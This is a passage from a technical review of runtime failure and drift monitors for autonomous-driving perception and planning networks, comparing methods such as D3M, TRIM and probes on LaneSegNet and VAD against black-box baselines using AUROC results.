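| Deep ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% | 14% |
| Test on softmax outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% | 16% |

D3M was usually somewhat worse than Detectron but far better than a test for any change in the outputs, especially with few inputs. But its results were unstable. On the heart data, the standard deviation between training runs was 33 percentage points, so two hospitals could follow the same procedure and get monitors that perform very differently.

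The researchers used hospital records to test D3M on harmless drift. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms, while the other methods raised more. When the researchers instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of older patients, performance fell clearly and every method detected the change.

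This is the right kind of comparison because it includes a drift that a good monitor should ignore, but it tests only one such drift, in tables of patient data. None of the image experiments included a harmless change, such as new scenery that the network handles well, so it is unknown whether D3M would avoid SelfOracle's false alarms.

Its settings would also need to change for a car. At 20 frames a second, a batch of 50 frames takes 2.5 seconds, so a 10 per cent false alarm rate would produce one false alarm every 25 seconds on average.

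### When the correct answer changes but the image does not

Concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged defeats all of these methods too. Suppose the network that infers speed limits is right on 970 of 1,000 street images, including all 200 that show unsigned streets, with an average confidence of 0.97. After the limit on unsigned streets falls from 50 to 30 km/h, the same answers are wrong on 230 images:

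| | Before the new law | After the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Error estimated from average confidence | 3% | 3% |
| True error | 3% | 23% |

The estimates from the difference of confidences and ATC also stay at 3 per cent, because both methods use the same scores. The POT estimate does not change because POT compares the outputs with the old training labels, and D3M measures no more disagreement than before.

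People can also cause this on purpose. Solozobov points out that fraudsters adapt their methods while keeping their transactions similar to legitimate ones, so the inputs look normal even as the model's decisions get worse.

POT would reveal the mismatch if engineers updated its reference labels by moving 20 per cent of streets from the 50 class to the 30 class. Li and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample when a drift may have changed how confidence relates to correctness. In the speed-limit example, checking 100 randomly chosen images against up-to-date labels would reveal about 23 errors instead of 3.

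## Missed objects: monitoring the activations of a 3D detector

A classifier outputs a confidence score for every image, so a monitor always has one to read. An object detector must also determine how many objects are in the scene. If it misses a pedestrian, it outputs no box, class or score for that person, so any estimate based on its confidence covers only the objects it found.

### Boxes, scores and the operating threshold

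A detector produces many candidate boxes per image, each with a position, a size, a class and a score between 0 and 1. Several candidates often cover the same object, so a step called *non-maximum suppression* keeps the one with the highest score and drops those that overlap it heavily. The detector then removes every remaining box whose score is below the *operating threshold*. Raising this threshold removes more false boxes but also makes the detector miss more objects.

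Engineers count the errors by matching the boxes to labelled objects. A match usually requires the same class and enough overlap, measured by intersection over union (IoU). A labelled object without a matching box is a miss.

The threshold can make average confidence rise while the detector gets worse. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians along a road, the threshold is 0.3, and fog comes in:

| | Clear weather | Fog |
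|---|---|---|
| 60 nearby pedestrians | Score 0.90 | Score 0.85 |
| 30 distant pedestrians | Score 0.50 | Score 0.20, removed |
| 10 hidden pedestrians | No box | No box |
| Boxes kept | 90 | 60 |
| Average score of kept boxes | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Pedestrians missed | 10 | 40 |

The fog lowered every score, but the average rose because it no longer included the lowest ones. The number of boxes fell from 90 to 60, but on a real road there could also be fewer boxes because there are fewer objects.

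In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) tested average confidence on real images. They averaged all box scores above 0.5 and treated a low average as a sign of failure. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes from Karlsruhe, the AUROC was 0.32 for one version of the detector and 0.36 for another, both worse than chance. On BDD, a larger collection from American roads, it was about 0.66 for both versions.

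### Predicting detection quality from internal features

Rahman and colleagues instead trained a second network to recognise the detector's failures from its internals. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman call this kind of self-monitoring *introspection* in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*.

The training labels came from *mean average precision* (mAP). Average precision summarises a detector's precision over all levels of recall for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. Rahman and colleagues ran the detector on labelled images not used to train it, computed the mAP of each image and marked the lowest-scoring share of the images as failures.

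The monitor took its input from the *backbone*, the part of the detector that extracts features. Each backbone layer outputs a stack of grids, called *channels*, whose values measure how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place in the image. The monitor used the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last layer. It reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 on KITTI and about 0.8 on BDD.

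Counting boxes might have worked as well as the internal features on KITTI. Rahman and colleagues assumed that crowded scenes are harder, so they treated a high count as a sign of failure and got AUROCs of 0.13 and 0.11. Treating a low count as the sign of failure would give 0.87 and 0.89. On BDD this reversed rule would reach only about 0.63, so the internal features were clearly better there.

A follow-up by Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, predicted mAP over ten consecutive frames. The mAP of a single frame can change sharply after a tiny change in viewpoint, so a frame-by-frame alarm would flicker. The new monitor used features from all the backbone's convolutional layers and reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93.

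A baseline that used only box scores, sizes and overlaps reached AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65, but these figures are doubtful. The paper reports the same four values for two different detectors, except that two of the values are swapped, and the baseline's other measures repeat in the same way. Two detectors are unlikely to produce the same values, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

### The monitor's own inputs drift too

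A monitor trained on activations is itself a neural network, and its inputs change when the detector's images change. *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect on such monitors by training them on one collection and testing them on the other. It compares Rahman and colleagues' channel statistics with two monitors that take the complete grids of the last layer as input, one of which first sets all but the strongest activations to zero. The table gives AUROCs for Faster R-CNN, a widely used camera detector.

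| Trained on | Tested on | Channel statistics | Complete grids | Strongest activations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | BDD | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| BDD | KITTI | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| KITTI | BDD | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

All three monitors lost most of their ability to distinguish good frames from bad. With another detector, both grid-based monitors trained on KITTI caught every failure on BDD, but their AUROCs were 0.38 and 0.50, so they were probably flagging almost every frame. The simple statistics transferred best overall, perhaps because they contain less detail specific to one dataset.

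Rahman and colleagues' ten-frame monitor had done much better on unfamiliar data. They trained the detector on one dataset and the monitor on a second, then tested both on a third. The monitor therefore learned from failures on images that were unfamiliar to the detector, which may explain the difference. Engineers can use the same approach if they have labelled data from outside the detector's training conditions.

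Retraining the detector can also make the monitor outdated, because it changes the activations. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) criticises activation monitors for not accounting for this. It proposes to learn rules that describe the weather, time of day and other operating conditions in which the detector is unreliable.

Using mAP to define failure can hide missed objects. If a detector finds the only pedestrian in a scene but misses five of ten cars, its average precision is about 1 for pedestrians and 0.5 for cars. The mAP is then about 0.75, above the limit of 0.5 that Yatbaz and colleagues used, so the frame counts as free of error. Their results also depended heavily on this limit. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered one monitor's AUROC on KITTI from 0.95 to 0.64.

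### How TRIM turns activations into an alarm

TRIM (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) is a monitor that looks directly for objects missed by CenterPoint, a detector that works on LiDAR data. A LiDAR scans the surroundings with laser pulses and returns a *point cloud*, the set of 3D points where the pulses hit something. A distant pedestrian may return only a few points. CenterPoint first looks for the centres of objects and then estimates a 3D box around each.

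TRIM leaves the detector unchanged and reads activations at up to three places: an early backbone block with 128 channels, a middle block with 256, and the "neck" after the backbone, also with 256. For each channel *c*, it computes five statistics over the whole grid:

$$s_c = [\mu_c,\ \sigma_c,\ m_c,\ p_{5,c},\ p_{95,c}]$$

The five statistics are the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. Computing them at all three places gives 5 × (128 + 256 + 256) = 3,200 numbers per frame. The best version uses only the two backbone blocks, which give 1,920.

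A small *temporal convolutional network* then combines the lists from the current frame and the three before it. It computes weighted sums over neighbouring frames, with weights learned in training, and outputs the probability that the detector is missing an object in the current frame. It uses no future frames, so it can run during driving.

The failure label covers a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. A frame counts as an error if at least one labelled road user in this corridor has no detected box of the same class within 3 metres. Only boxes with a score of at least 0.1 count.

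This definition is lenient in two ways. A pedestrian on the road counts as found even if the detector places them almost 3 metres away on the pavement. A box with a score of 0.15 also counts, although a car with a higher operating threshold would ignore it. However, the whole frame counts as an error if the detector misses a single object anywhere in the corridor. The alarm also does not show where the missing object is.

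### An alarm in four frames out of five

The data came from NuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes with two labelled frames a second. Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM on 560 scenes, used 140 to choose its settings and tested it on another 150. The test scenes contained 6,019 frames, of which 918 were errors.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Highest box score | 0.436 | 96% |
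| Highest box score, averaged over four frames | 0.423 | 96% |
| Distance to 50 similar error-free frames | 0.617 | 87% |
| TRIM, two blocks, one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| TRIM, two blocks, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |
| TRIM, all three places, one frame | 0.679 | 83% |
| TRIM, all three places, four frames | 0.692 | 83% |

The box-score baselines treat a low maximum score as a sign of danger. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that they perform worse than chance because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, and so have higher maximum scores. A single nearby car can score 0.9 however many others the detector misses. Beating these baselines is therefore only weak evidence that TRIM would beat a good monitor based on outputs.

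Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, report a stronger baseline for camera detectors, a trained classifier with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85. Their own monitor, which combines features from four backbone layers, reached 0.72 to 0.91. They say the baseline uses only the detector's confidence scores, but elsewhere they describe the work they cite for it as using internal activations, so it is unclear how much of the baseline's performance came from the detector's outputs.

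TRIM's best AUROC of 0.704 is too low for a useful alarm on its own. At 95 per cent recall, the monitor detects about 872 of the 918 error frames but also raises about 3,870 false alarms. It raises an alarm on 79 per cent of frames, and only 18 per cent of those alarms are correct, compared with 15 per cent if it raised an alarm on every frame. At 80 per cent recall, the false alarm rate is still 50 per cent.

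Yatbaz and colleagues draw the same practical conclusion and recommend TRIM as an additional signal that needs little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism. Computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a fast graphics card, and the final network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

### What the earlier frames add

Yatbaz and colleagues designed TRIM around the idea that failures often develop gradually, for instance as a parked van hides more and more of a cyclist. Adding three earlier frames to the two-block version raised the AUROC by 0.018 and lowered the false alarm rate at 95 per cent recall by six points. With all three places, the added frames raised the AUROC by 0.013 but did not improve the false alarm rate.

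The gain is small but probably real, because every longer window scored higher than the single frame. The three training runs of the best version differed by only about 0.003, but they all used the same test scenes. The choice of scenes matters more. The same monitor scored 0.736 on the scenes used to choose its settings, 0.032 higher than on the test scenes. Comparing both versions on the same scenes removes much of this variation, but how much remains is unknown.

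It is also doubtful that TRIM recognises gradual developments. With all three places, two frames gave an AUROC of 0.694 and eight gave only 0.697. If slow trends mattered much, the longer window should have helped more. A simpler explanation for the gain over a single frame is that the second frame averages out some noise. Yatbaz and colleagues could have tested this by averaging the single-frame monitor's scores over several frames, but they did not.

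Yatbaz and colleagues also trained versions of TRIM to predict errors in later frames. The AUROC was 0.697 for predictions half a second ahead and 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead. However, if the detector misses a cyclist now, it will probably still miss that cyclist half a second later, so a monitor can predict the later error by recognising the current one. As Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge, these results do not measure how early TRIM would warn of a new miss.

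### Why an earlier monitor scored 0.93

Two years earlier, *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) reported an AUROC of 0.93 for a monitor of the same detector on the same dataset. The monitor fed the activations from a single frame to an image classifier. The paper had already replaced mAP with missed objects as the label, but it counted an object as missed unless a box overlapped it with an IoU above 0.7, and it did not limit the test to the road ahead.

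Under that rule, shifting a 60-centimetre-wide box sideways by 11 centimetres turns a detected pedestrian into a miss. A busy junction would then nearly always contain an error, so a monitor could score well by recognising busy scenes. TRIM's narrower corridor and 3-metre tolerance make this less effective. The AUROC of 0.70 may therefore reflect a harder and more relevant task rather than a worse monitor.

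TRIM may also have lost accuracy by summarizing the activations, because five statistics per channel cannot show where in the scene something is wrong. In the 2024 test, a monitor using complete grids from the last layer reached 0.89, while one using only their mean, maximum and standard deviation reached 0.73. Yatbaz and colleagues did not run a monitor with complete grids on TRIM's task, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

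In both studies, the middle layers worked better than later ones. In the 2024 study, the middle layer did better than the last layer on both datasets. In TRIM, the middle block alone reached 0.694, compared with 0.637 for the neck. Earlier layers have a finer grid, which probably helps when an object has only a few laser points.

Neither experiment shows how well the monitor would work under drift, because each drew its training and test scenes from the same collection. The sharp losses in transfer between KITTI and BDD are a reason for caution, although TRIM's simple statistics resemble the features that transferred best.

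### Score thresholds in fog and at night

Engineers can also respond to drift by changing the operating threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, studied this with YOLOv8x, a camera detector that they left unchanged. They used *conformal risk control*, which picks the highest threshold that keeps the expected share of missed objects within a budget α. If R̂(τ) is the average share missed at threshold τ over *n* labelled calibration images, the threshold must satisfy

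$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 100 calibration images and a budget of 20 per cent, the average share of objects missed in those images can be at most 19.2 per cent. The margin of 0.8 percentage points allows for the limited number of images. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same conditions as the calibration images.

The miss rate exceeded the allowed rate in some conditions. On DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs in bad weather, one threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand together missed 25 per cent of objects in fog. On BDD, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent at night, so a threshold fixed in good conditions cannot guarantee the same miss rate elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues did not test the clear-day threshold on DAWN's fog or rain.

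A separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back within the limit, but it produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false boxes per image on DAWN and between 43 and 117 at night. The night-time output would be almost useless for planning a route through traffic. The car must also identify which condition it is in, and the researchers could not reliably recognise fog from the camera alone.

Lowering the threshold recovers a missed object only if the detector has produced a candidate box for it. Between 11 and 18 per cent of objects had no matching box even at a score of 0.001, so no threshold could have kept the share of missed objects to 10 per cent.

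Taylor and colleagues therefore propose letting engineers directly set λ, the number of false boxes they would accept to avoid one miss. The system should then keep every box whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1 per cent for λ = 10. A second model estimates this probability from the detector's outputs, and its estimates were well calibrated on BDD. In DAWN's fog images, however, about 17 per cent of the boxes estimated at close to 9.1 per cent were real. The estimates were too low, so the system probably discarded boxes worth keeping.

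### Better calibration, same missed objects

Correcting such probabilities can make the boxes' confidence scores accurate without making the detector find more objects. In the example with 100 pedestrians, all 60 boxes that remain in the fog contain real pedestrians, so their average score of 0.85 is too low. Perfect recalibration would raise it to 1.00 and reduce the calibration error to zero, but the detector would still miss 40 pedestrians.

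Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kuzucu and others that found this pattern on street scenes with synthetic fog. Kuzucu's team used *isotonic regression*, which corrects each score without ever reversing the order of two boxes. This reduced the calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, on a measure that also accounts for the boxes' positions, but the detector still located objects less accurately in the fog.

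Misses can also make up most of a detector's errors under drift. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Oksuz and others, who trained a detector on one driving dataset and ran it on another. At its operating threshold, the detector missed 58 per cent of the objects, while 13 per cent of its boxes were false. A confidence metric computed from those boxes could be perfectly calibrated and still not reveal the missed objects.

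## Testing whether internal access improves failure prediction

TRIM and similar monitors can predict some of a detector's failures from its activations, but their designers compared them mostly with weak alternatives, such as the highest box score. A monitor that uses only the network's outputs might do just as well if engineers trained it with the same care, so it is unclear whether an operator needs the activations.

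*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests whether internal access improves failure prediction on two driving networks. It separates the *marginal* value of internal features, which is how well they predict failure on their own, from their *incremental* value, which is how much they improve a monitor that already uses the information available from outside the network. The two can differ greatly, just as a second speedometer in a car can show the speed accurately but add nothing for a driver who can read the first.

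### A map network, a planner and three questions

Li, Jia and colleagues (2023) designed *LaneSegNet*, a network that turns images from the cameras around a car into a map of the nearby lanes. It first converts the images into a *bird's-eye view*, a grid of features laid out as if seen from above. It then predicts each lane's centreline, its two boundaries and the type of line painted on them.

The second network, VAD (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), outputs a driving plan. It also starts from camera images and a bird's-eye view, which it uses to locate road users and the edges of the road. In the audited version, 512 internal numbers then summarise the scene for planning. VAD combines these with a command (left, right or straight on) and, optionally, measurements of the car's own motion to compute six waypoints for the next three seconds.

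Advani and colleagues left both networks unchanged and investigated three questions:

1. **Novelty.** Do errors become more common when the internal features look unlike those of the training frames?
2. **Prediction.** Can a *probe*, a small network trained on labelled failures, predict failure from the internal features?
3. **Increment.** Does a strong monitor that lacks the internal features improve when it gets them?

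For the first question, they compressed the features to a shorter list *z* and fitted a *Gaussian mixture model*, which describes the training data as a sum of K bell-shaped clusters. The novelty score of a new frame is

$$s(z) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

where πₖ is the weight of cluster *k*, μₖ its centre and Σₖ its spread. The score is high when *z* lies far from every cluster. Computing it requires no failure labels, although Advani and colleagues did use labels to set the alarm threshold.

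The answer to the third question depends on how good the monitor without internal features is. This monitor uses only black-box information. For LaneSegNet, it uses 167 numbers computed from the predicted lanes, including their confidence, length and curvature, how constant their width is, and how close they lie to possible duplicates. For VAD, it uses only 24 numbers: three for the command, nine for the car's own motion (the *ego state*) and twelve for the waypoint coordinates.

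### Errors in LaneSegNet's maps

Advani and colleagues had to label each frame as a failure or not, although a map of several lanes is rarely entirely right or wrong. They paired predicted lanes with true ones and discarded pairs that were too far apart. For each remaining pair, they measured the *Chamfer distance*, the average distance from points on one line to the nearest point on the other, in both directions. They averaged this over the centreline and the two boundaries, then over all pairs in the frame. They counted a frame as a failure if the result exceeded 0.5 metres. For example, a frame would fail if every lane were drawn 60 centimetres too far to the left.

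The test covered 4,439 frames from OpenLane-V2, a public collection of road scenes:

| Information used | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera features | Novelty | 0.679 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Novelty | 0.729 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Probe | 0.773 |
| Camera and bird's-eye-view features | Probe | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes, as raw geometry | Trained network | 0.809 |
| Predicted lanes, as 167 numbers | Trained network | 0.825 |
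| The 167 numbers and both kinds of features | Trained network | 0.811 |

For LaneSegNet, unfamiliar features were associated with larger errors, and a trained probe predicted failures better than novelty did. The outputs alone predicted failures better still, and adding the internal features to them did not help. A bad map may often be recognisable without knowledge of the true road, for instance because a lane changes width abruptly or two predicted lanes lie almost on top of each other.

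The comparison put the internal features at a disadvantage because the audit compressed them heavily. LaneSegNet's bird's-eye view is a grid of 200 by 100 cells that covers 100 by 50 metres. Advani and colleagues averaged it into four quarters of 50 by 25 metres, which removes most of the detail needed to notice a boundary half a metre out of place. The 167 output numbers, by contrast, came from the exact predicted lines. The audit also did not test the *lane queries*, the internal values from which LaneSegNet directly computes each lane.

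### What "no statistically resolved improvement" means

The AUROC fell by 0.0135 when Advani and colleagues added the internal features to the outputs. To see how much of this difference could be chance, they used a *bootstrap*. They built a new test set by drawing whole groups of related frames at random, with replacement, and calculated the difference in AUROC between the two monitors. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95 per cent of the differences as the confidence interval. They drew groups because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so drawing single frames would have made the result look too certain.

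| Way of adding the internal features | Change in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One network with all inputs | −0.0135 | −0.0347 to 0.0080 |
| The same, over five training runs | +0.0061 | −0.0158 to 0.0273 |
| Two separate monitors, scores combined afterwards | +0.0069 | −0.0021 to 0.0151 |

All three intervals include zero, so the data do not show whether the internal features help or harm. This is the meaning of "no statistically resolved improvement" in the audit. The results are consistent with an improvement of one or two points, but not five.

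An improvement of that size would make little practical difference. If the car rejected the 40 per cent of frames with the highest risk scores, failures would make up 23.5 per cent of the remaining frames using outputs alone and 22.9 per cent using the combined scores. The direction of the effect also changed when Advani and colleagues repeated the training (first two rows of the table), so the gap between 0.825 and 0.811 is not evidence that internal features do harm. The researchers give no interval for the larger gap between the outputs (0.825) and the internal probe (0.780).

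### VAD's path errors

For VAD, the main label compares the planned path with the one the human driver took in the recording. A frame is a failure if the average distance between the two, over the six waypoints, exceeds 2 metres. Advani and colleagues repeated the test with five other definitions of failure on recordings from NuScenes. The table gives AUROCs:

| Failure | Internal features | Command, ego state and planned path | Both |
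|---|---|---|---|
| Path error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Path error above 2 m, or a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to the side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction wrong by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
| Contact with the road's edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Under the second definition, about 31 per cent of the 5,119 test frames were failures. If the car rejects the fifth of frames that the monitor rates riskiest, the published failure rates imply that about 77 per cent of the rejected frames are failures when the monitor uses internal features, 89 per cent when it uses black-box information, and 86 per cent when it uses both. Advani and colleagues plot the confidence intervals for VAD without giving the values, and report no statistically clear improvement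 from adding the internal features.

The black-box monitor is strong because it can compare the plan with the car's current motion. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres a second and VAD plans to continue at 8.5. If the driver keeps going at the same speed, the gap grows by 1.5 metres every second and averages 2.6 metres over the six waypoints, so the frame is a failure. The monitor needs both the speed and the plan to detect this. In the test that included collisions, it scored 0.753 with the ego state and command, 0.815 with the planned path and command, and 0.900 with all three. The internal probe scored 0.844, so an audit that used either of the weaker versions as its baseline would have reached the opposite conclusion about internal access.

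NuScenes suits this kind of monitor unusually well. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that 73.9 per cent of the data show a car driving straight ahead, where a forecast based on its current motion is usually good. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that a small network without camera images could match perception-based planners on nuScenes. The monitor can therefore learn roughly what the human driver will do next and flag plans that differ. The ego state would probably be less informative in a city with more junctions and sudden stops.

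The same tendency may explain why novelty did not predict VAD's failures. Its AUROC was at chance for camera features (0.500) and near chance for bird's-eye-view features (0.526). When Li, Yu and their co-workers gave blank camera images to a version of VAD that uses the ego state, the plans became only slightly worse. If a plan hardly depends on the images, unusual images are a poor sign of a bad plan. However, Advani and colleagues averaged the camera and bird's-eye-view features over the whole image or grid, and they did not compute a novelty score for the 512 planning numbers that the successful probe used.

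The audit's comparisons measure how much internal features help a particular kind of small monitor, not how much information those features contain. VAD computes its path from the 512 internal numbers, the command and, in some versions, the ego state, so a monitor with all of these could in principle reconstruct the path exactly. Adding the path can help only because a small monitor with limited training data doesn't learn to do this. Giving a monitor the 512 extra numbers cannot remove information, yet the AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.917, probably because the extra inputs made training harder or simply by chance. A better-designed monitor might get more out of the internal features.

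### When the planned path helps define the failure

The path-error test is partly circular because the black-box monitor takes the planned path as input, and the label is the distance between that path and the driver's. A deployed monitor would also have the planned path, so using it is fair. But the monitor may succeed by learning which plans human drivers rarely follow, whether or not those plans are dangerous. A plan to brake early for a pedestrian may be safe and still count as a failure because the driver braked later. VAD's plans differed from the drivers' paths mostly in speed or timing. After three seconds, 79 per cent of the frames examined were more than 1 metre off along the path, but only 32 per cent were that far off to the side.

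Advani and colleagues therefore added two failure definitions that depend on the surroundings. *Agent clearance* is the distance the car would keep from the true future positions of vehicles and pedestrians if it followed the plan. A clearance below 1 metre counts as a failure, and this occurred in 13 per cent of frames. *Boundary contact* occurs when the planned path touches the edge of the road and the driver's path does not, which happened in 15 per cent of frames. The planned path still contributes to both labels, but the black-box monitor has no information about other road users or the road's edge.

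Internal features predicted boundary contact less well than the black-box information did (0.780 against 0.818), and adding them to that information gave no resolved improvement. On clearance, the two monitors tied at about 0.70. One would expect internal features to have an advantage on both outcomes, because VAD uses them to represent exactly these things.

That tie leaves the third question open. Two monitors with the same AUROC may detect different failures, in which case combining them would outperform either one. The audit reports no combined result for clearance. The black-box monitor was also weaker than it had to be, because it did not use VAD's predictions of the current and future positions of other road users, which are also outputs.

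*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar failure, in which VAD's plan comes within 1 metre of a road user. Its monitor, RiskMonitor, reached an AUROC of 0.851 using internal features for the plan and for each road user. Adding the predicted positions and paths raised this to 0.907, an improvement of 0.057 (interval 0.029 to 0.083). The definitions of failure differ somewhat, but the gap between 0.851 and the audit's 0.705 suggests that the audit's probes missed much of the information in the internal features.

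Xiong and colleagues instead tested the gain from adding outputs to internal features. They did not train a monitor on the outputs alone, and the output-based methods they compared with RiskMonitor were fixed calculations, such as a rule that checks whether the predicted paths overlap (0.716). So neither study shows whether internal features would improve a trained monitor that already uses all of VAD's outputs.

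RiskMonitor also provides some evidence about missed objects, where a monitor based on outputs should be weakest. In 96 of the 463 frames with such a conflict, VAD had not detected the road user concerned. Using internal features alone, RiskMonitor ranked these frames above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.818, so a missed object can still affect the network's internal features, or at least misses tend to occur in recognisable situations. Adding the outputs raised the AUROC to 0.922 even though the missed objects had no detected boxes, possibly because RiskMonitor also uses candidate boxes whose scores are too low to count as detections.

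### High AUROC from recognising turns

All three monitors had AUROCs above 0.9 on the test of the final direction, but Advani and colleagues show that these scores are misleading. VAD's planned direction is rarely wrong by more than 10 degrees on a straight road but often is in a turn, so a monitor can score well by recognising turns. A monitor given only the command reached 0.795.

This can happen whenever the test data mix situations, or *regimes*, with different failure rates. If *a*ᵣ is the share of all failures that occur in regime *r* and *b*ₛ the share of all safe frames in regime *s*, the pooled AUROC is

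$$A = \sum_r \sum_s a_r\, b_s\, A_{rs}$$

Here A_rs is the probability that a failure in regime *r* gets a higher risk score than a safe frame in regime *s*, with ties counting as half. Only the terms with *r* = *s* measure how well the monitor separates failures from safe frames within the same regime.

For example, a test set might contain 800 frames on straight roads, 16 of them failures, and 200 frames in turns, 100 of them failures. A monitor that gives every turn a high score and every straight road a low one has a pooled AUROC of 0.87. Within each regime its AUROC is 0.5, because all the frames there have the same score. In the audit, all monitors were close to chance on strongly curved paths, where most wrong directions occur.

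The sideways error has the same problem, but to a lesser degree. It exceeded 1 metre in 25 per cent of frames on nearly straight paths and 53 per cent on strongly curved ones. On the strongly curved paths, the best AUROC dropped from 0.909 to about 0.70. Advani and colleagues do not break down the main path error in this way. A car waiting at a traffic light can hardly be 2 metres off its path, so part of the 0.924 may come from telling stationary cars from moving ones.

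A monitor like this would correctly report more risk when a car moves from a motorway to winding roads. But if fog made VAD misjudge twice as many bends, the monitor's scores might hardly change, because they mostly reflect how often the car turns.

### Two networks, light probes and recorded drives

Advani and colleagues tested two networks, both from 2023, and do not claim that their findings about internal features apply generally. One of the networks, LaneSegNet, is still used as a baseline, for example in *Learning Lane-Structured Conditioning Fields for Online HD Mapping* (2026). The probes were deliberately small, and other ways of combining the information might give a different result.

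Internal features did perform better in a similar comparison in another field. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studied failures of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. A score based on internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.787 (interval 0.708 to 0.857) and beat monitors that used only the text or the structure of the agent's steps. Developers may therefore have to test whether internal access is worth having for each system.

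The definition of failure for LaneSegNet has a serious gap because it covers only lanes that the network found. If the network draws two of six lanes accurately and misses the other four, the frame counts as a success. The audit excluded frames in which no predicted lane matches a true one, since they have no score. Roughly one in thirteen of the approximately 4,800 validation frames is missing from the results, possibly including some with the worst maps.

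The VAD tests are *open-loop*, meaning the network plans from recorded images but its plan never moves the car. Any contact with the road's edge occurs only on a map, and VAD cannot correct its course half a second later. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, also lists the evidence for VAD's planning as open-loop and limited.

### From familiar recordings to drift

The audit did not test drift detection. It trained its monitors on one part of each collection and tested them on other scenes from the same collection, without deliberately changing the weather, city or camera. A novelty score near chance therefore shows only that unusual features did not indicate errors among fairly familiar frames. The score might still detect drift such as the arrival of winter.

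Internal features may still be better for detecting changes in the data. In Badea and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, a test on hidden values detected far more image alterations than a test on outputs. But a monitor can also use rich image features without access to the monitored network. Keser and colleagues obtained such features from a separate foundation model. The audit did not include a monitor of this kind.

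Either black-box or white-box monitors could be better at predicting failures during drift. In thick fog, LaneSegNet might draw a neat, straight road because most roads in its training data were straight. Its output numbers would then look normal, while its bird's-eye-view features might look very unusual. But probes on internal features can also fail when the images change, as the activation monitors for object detectors did when Yatbaz and colleagues moved them from one driving dataset to another. The black-box monitor for VAD relies on how drivers usually behave at a given speed, so it may be less reliable on snow, where they may behave differently.

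Engineers could settle this by applying the audit's method to different data. They would train one monitor with internal features and one without on data from clear days, fix both thresholds, and run both on the same drives in fog, in snow and at night. They would then compare how many failures each detects and how many false alarms it raises, using a bootstrap over whole drives. For now, the audit gives the operator of a sealed product good reason to try a black-box failure monitor in familiar conditions, if labelled failures are available to train it.

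## Aircraft landing: judging a monitor by its effect on the system

An aircraft on final approach can calculate its position from a camera image if software first finds the runway in the image. Dario and colleagues used this task to compare monitors of the operating conditions, the image and the runway detector. They counted the errors each monitor stopped and the good results it discarded.

The detector was a small version of YOLOv5 trained on synthetic images from Google Earth Studio. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 available training images showed approaches that the system was meant to fly, so the rest were discarded. The training images covered 22 runways, and the 2,212 test images covered 79 others. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew a false box, or placed the box too inaccurately (an IoU below 0.7).

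### Checking the approach, the image and the detector

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which engineers design a system. Here it requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway and a position inside a cone that leads to the runway. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away, within 4 degrees to either side, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. The domain also limits its roll, pitch and yaw.

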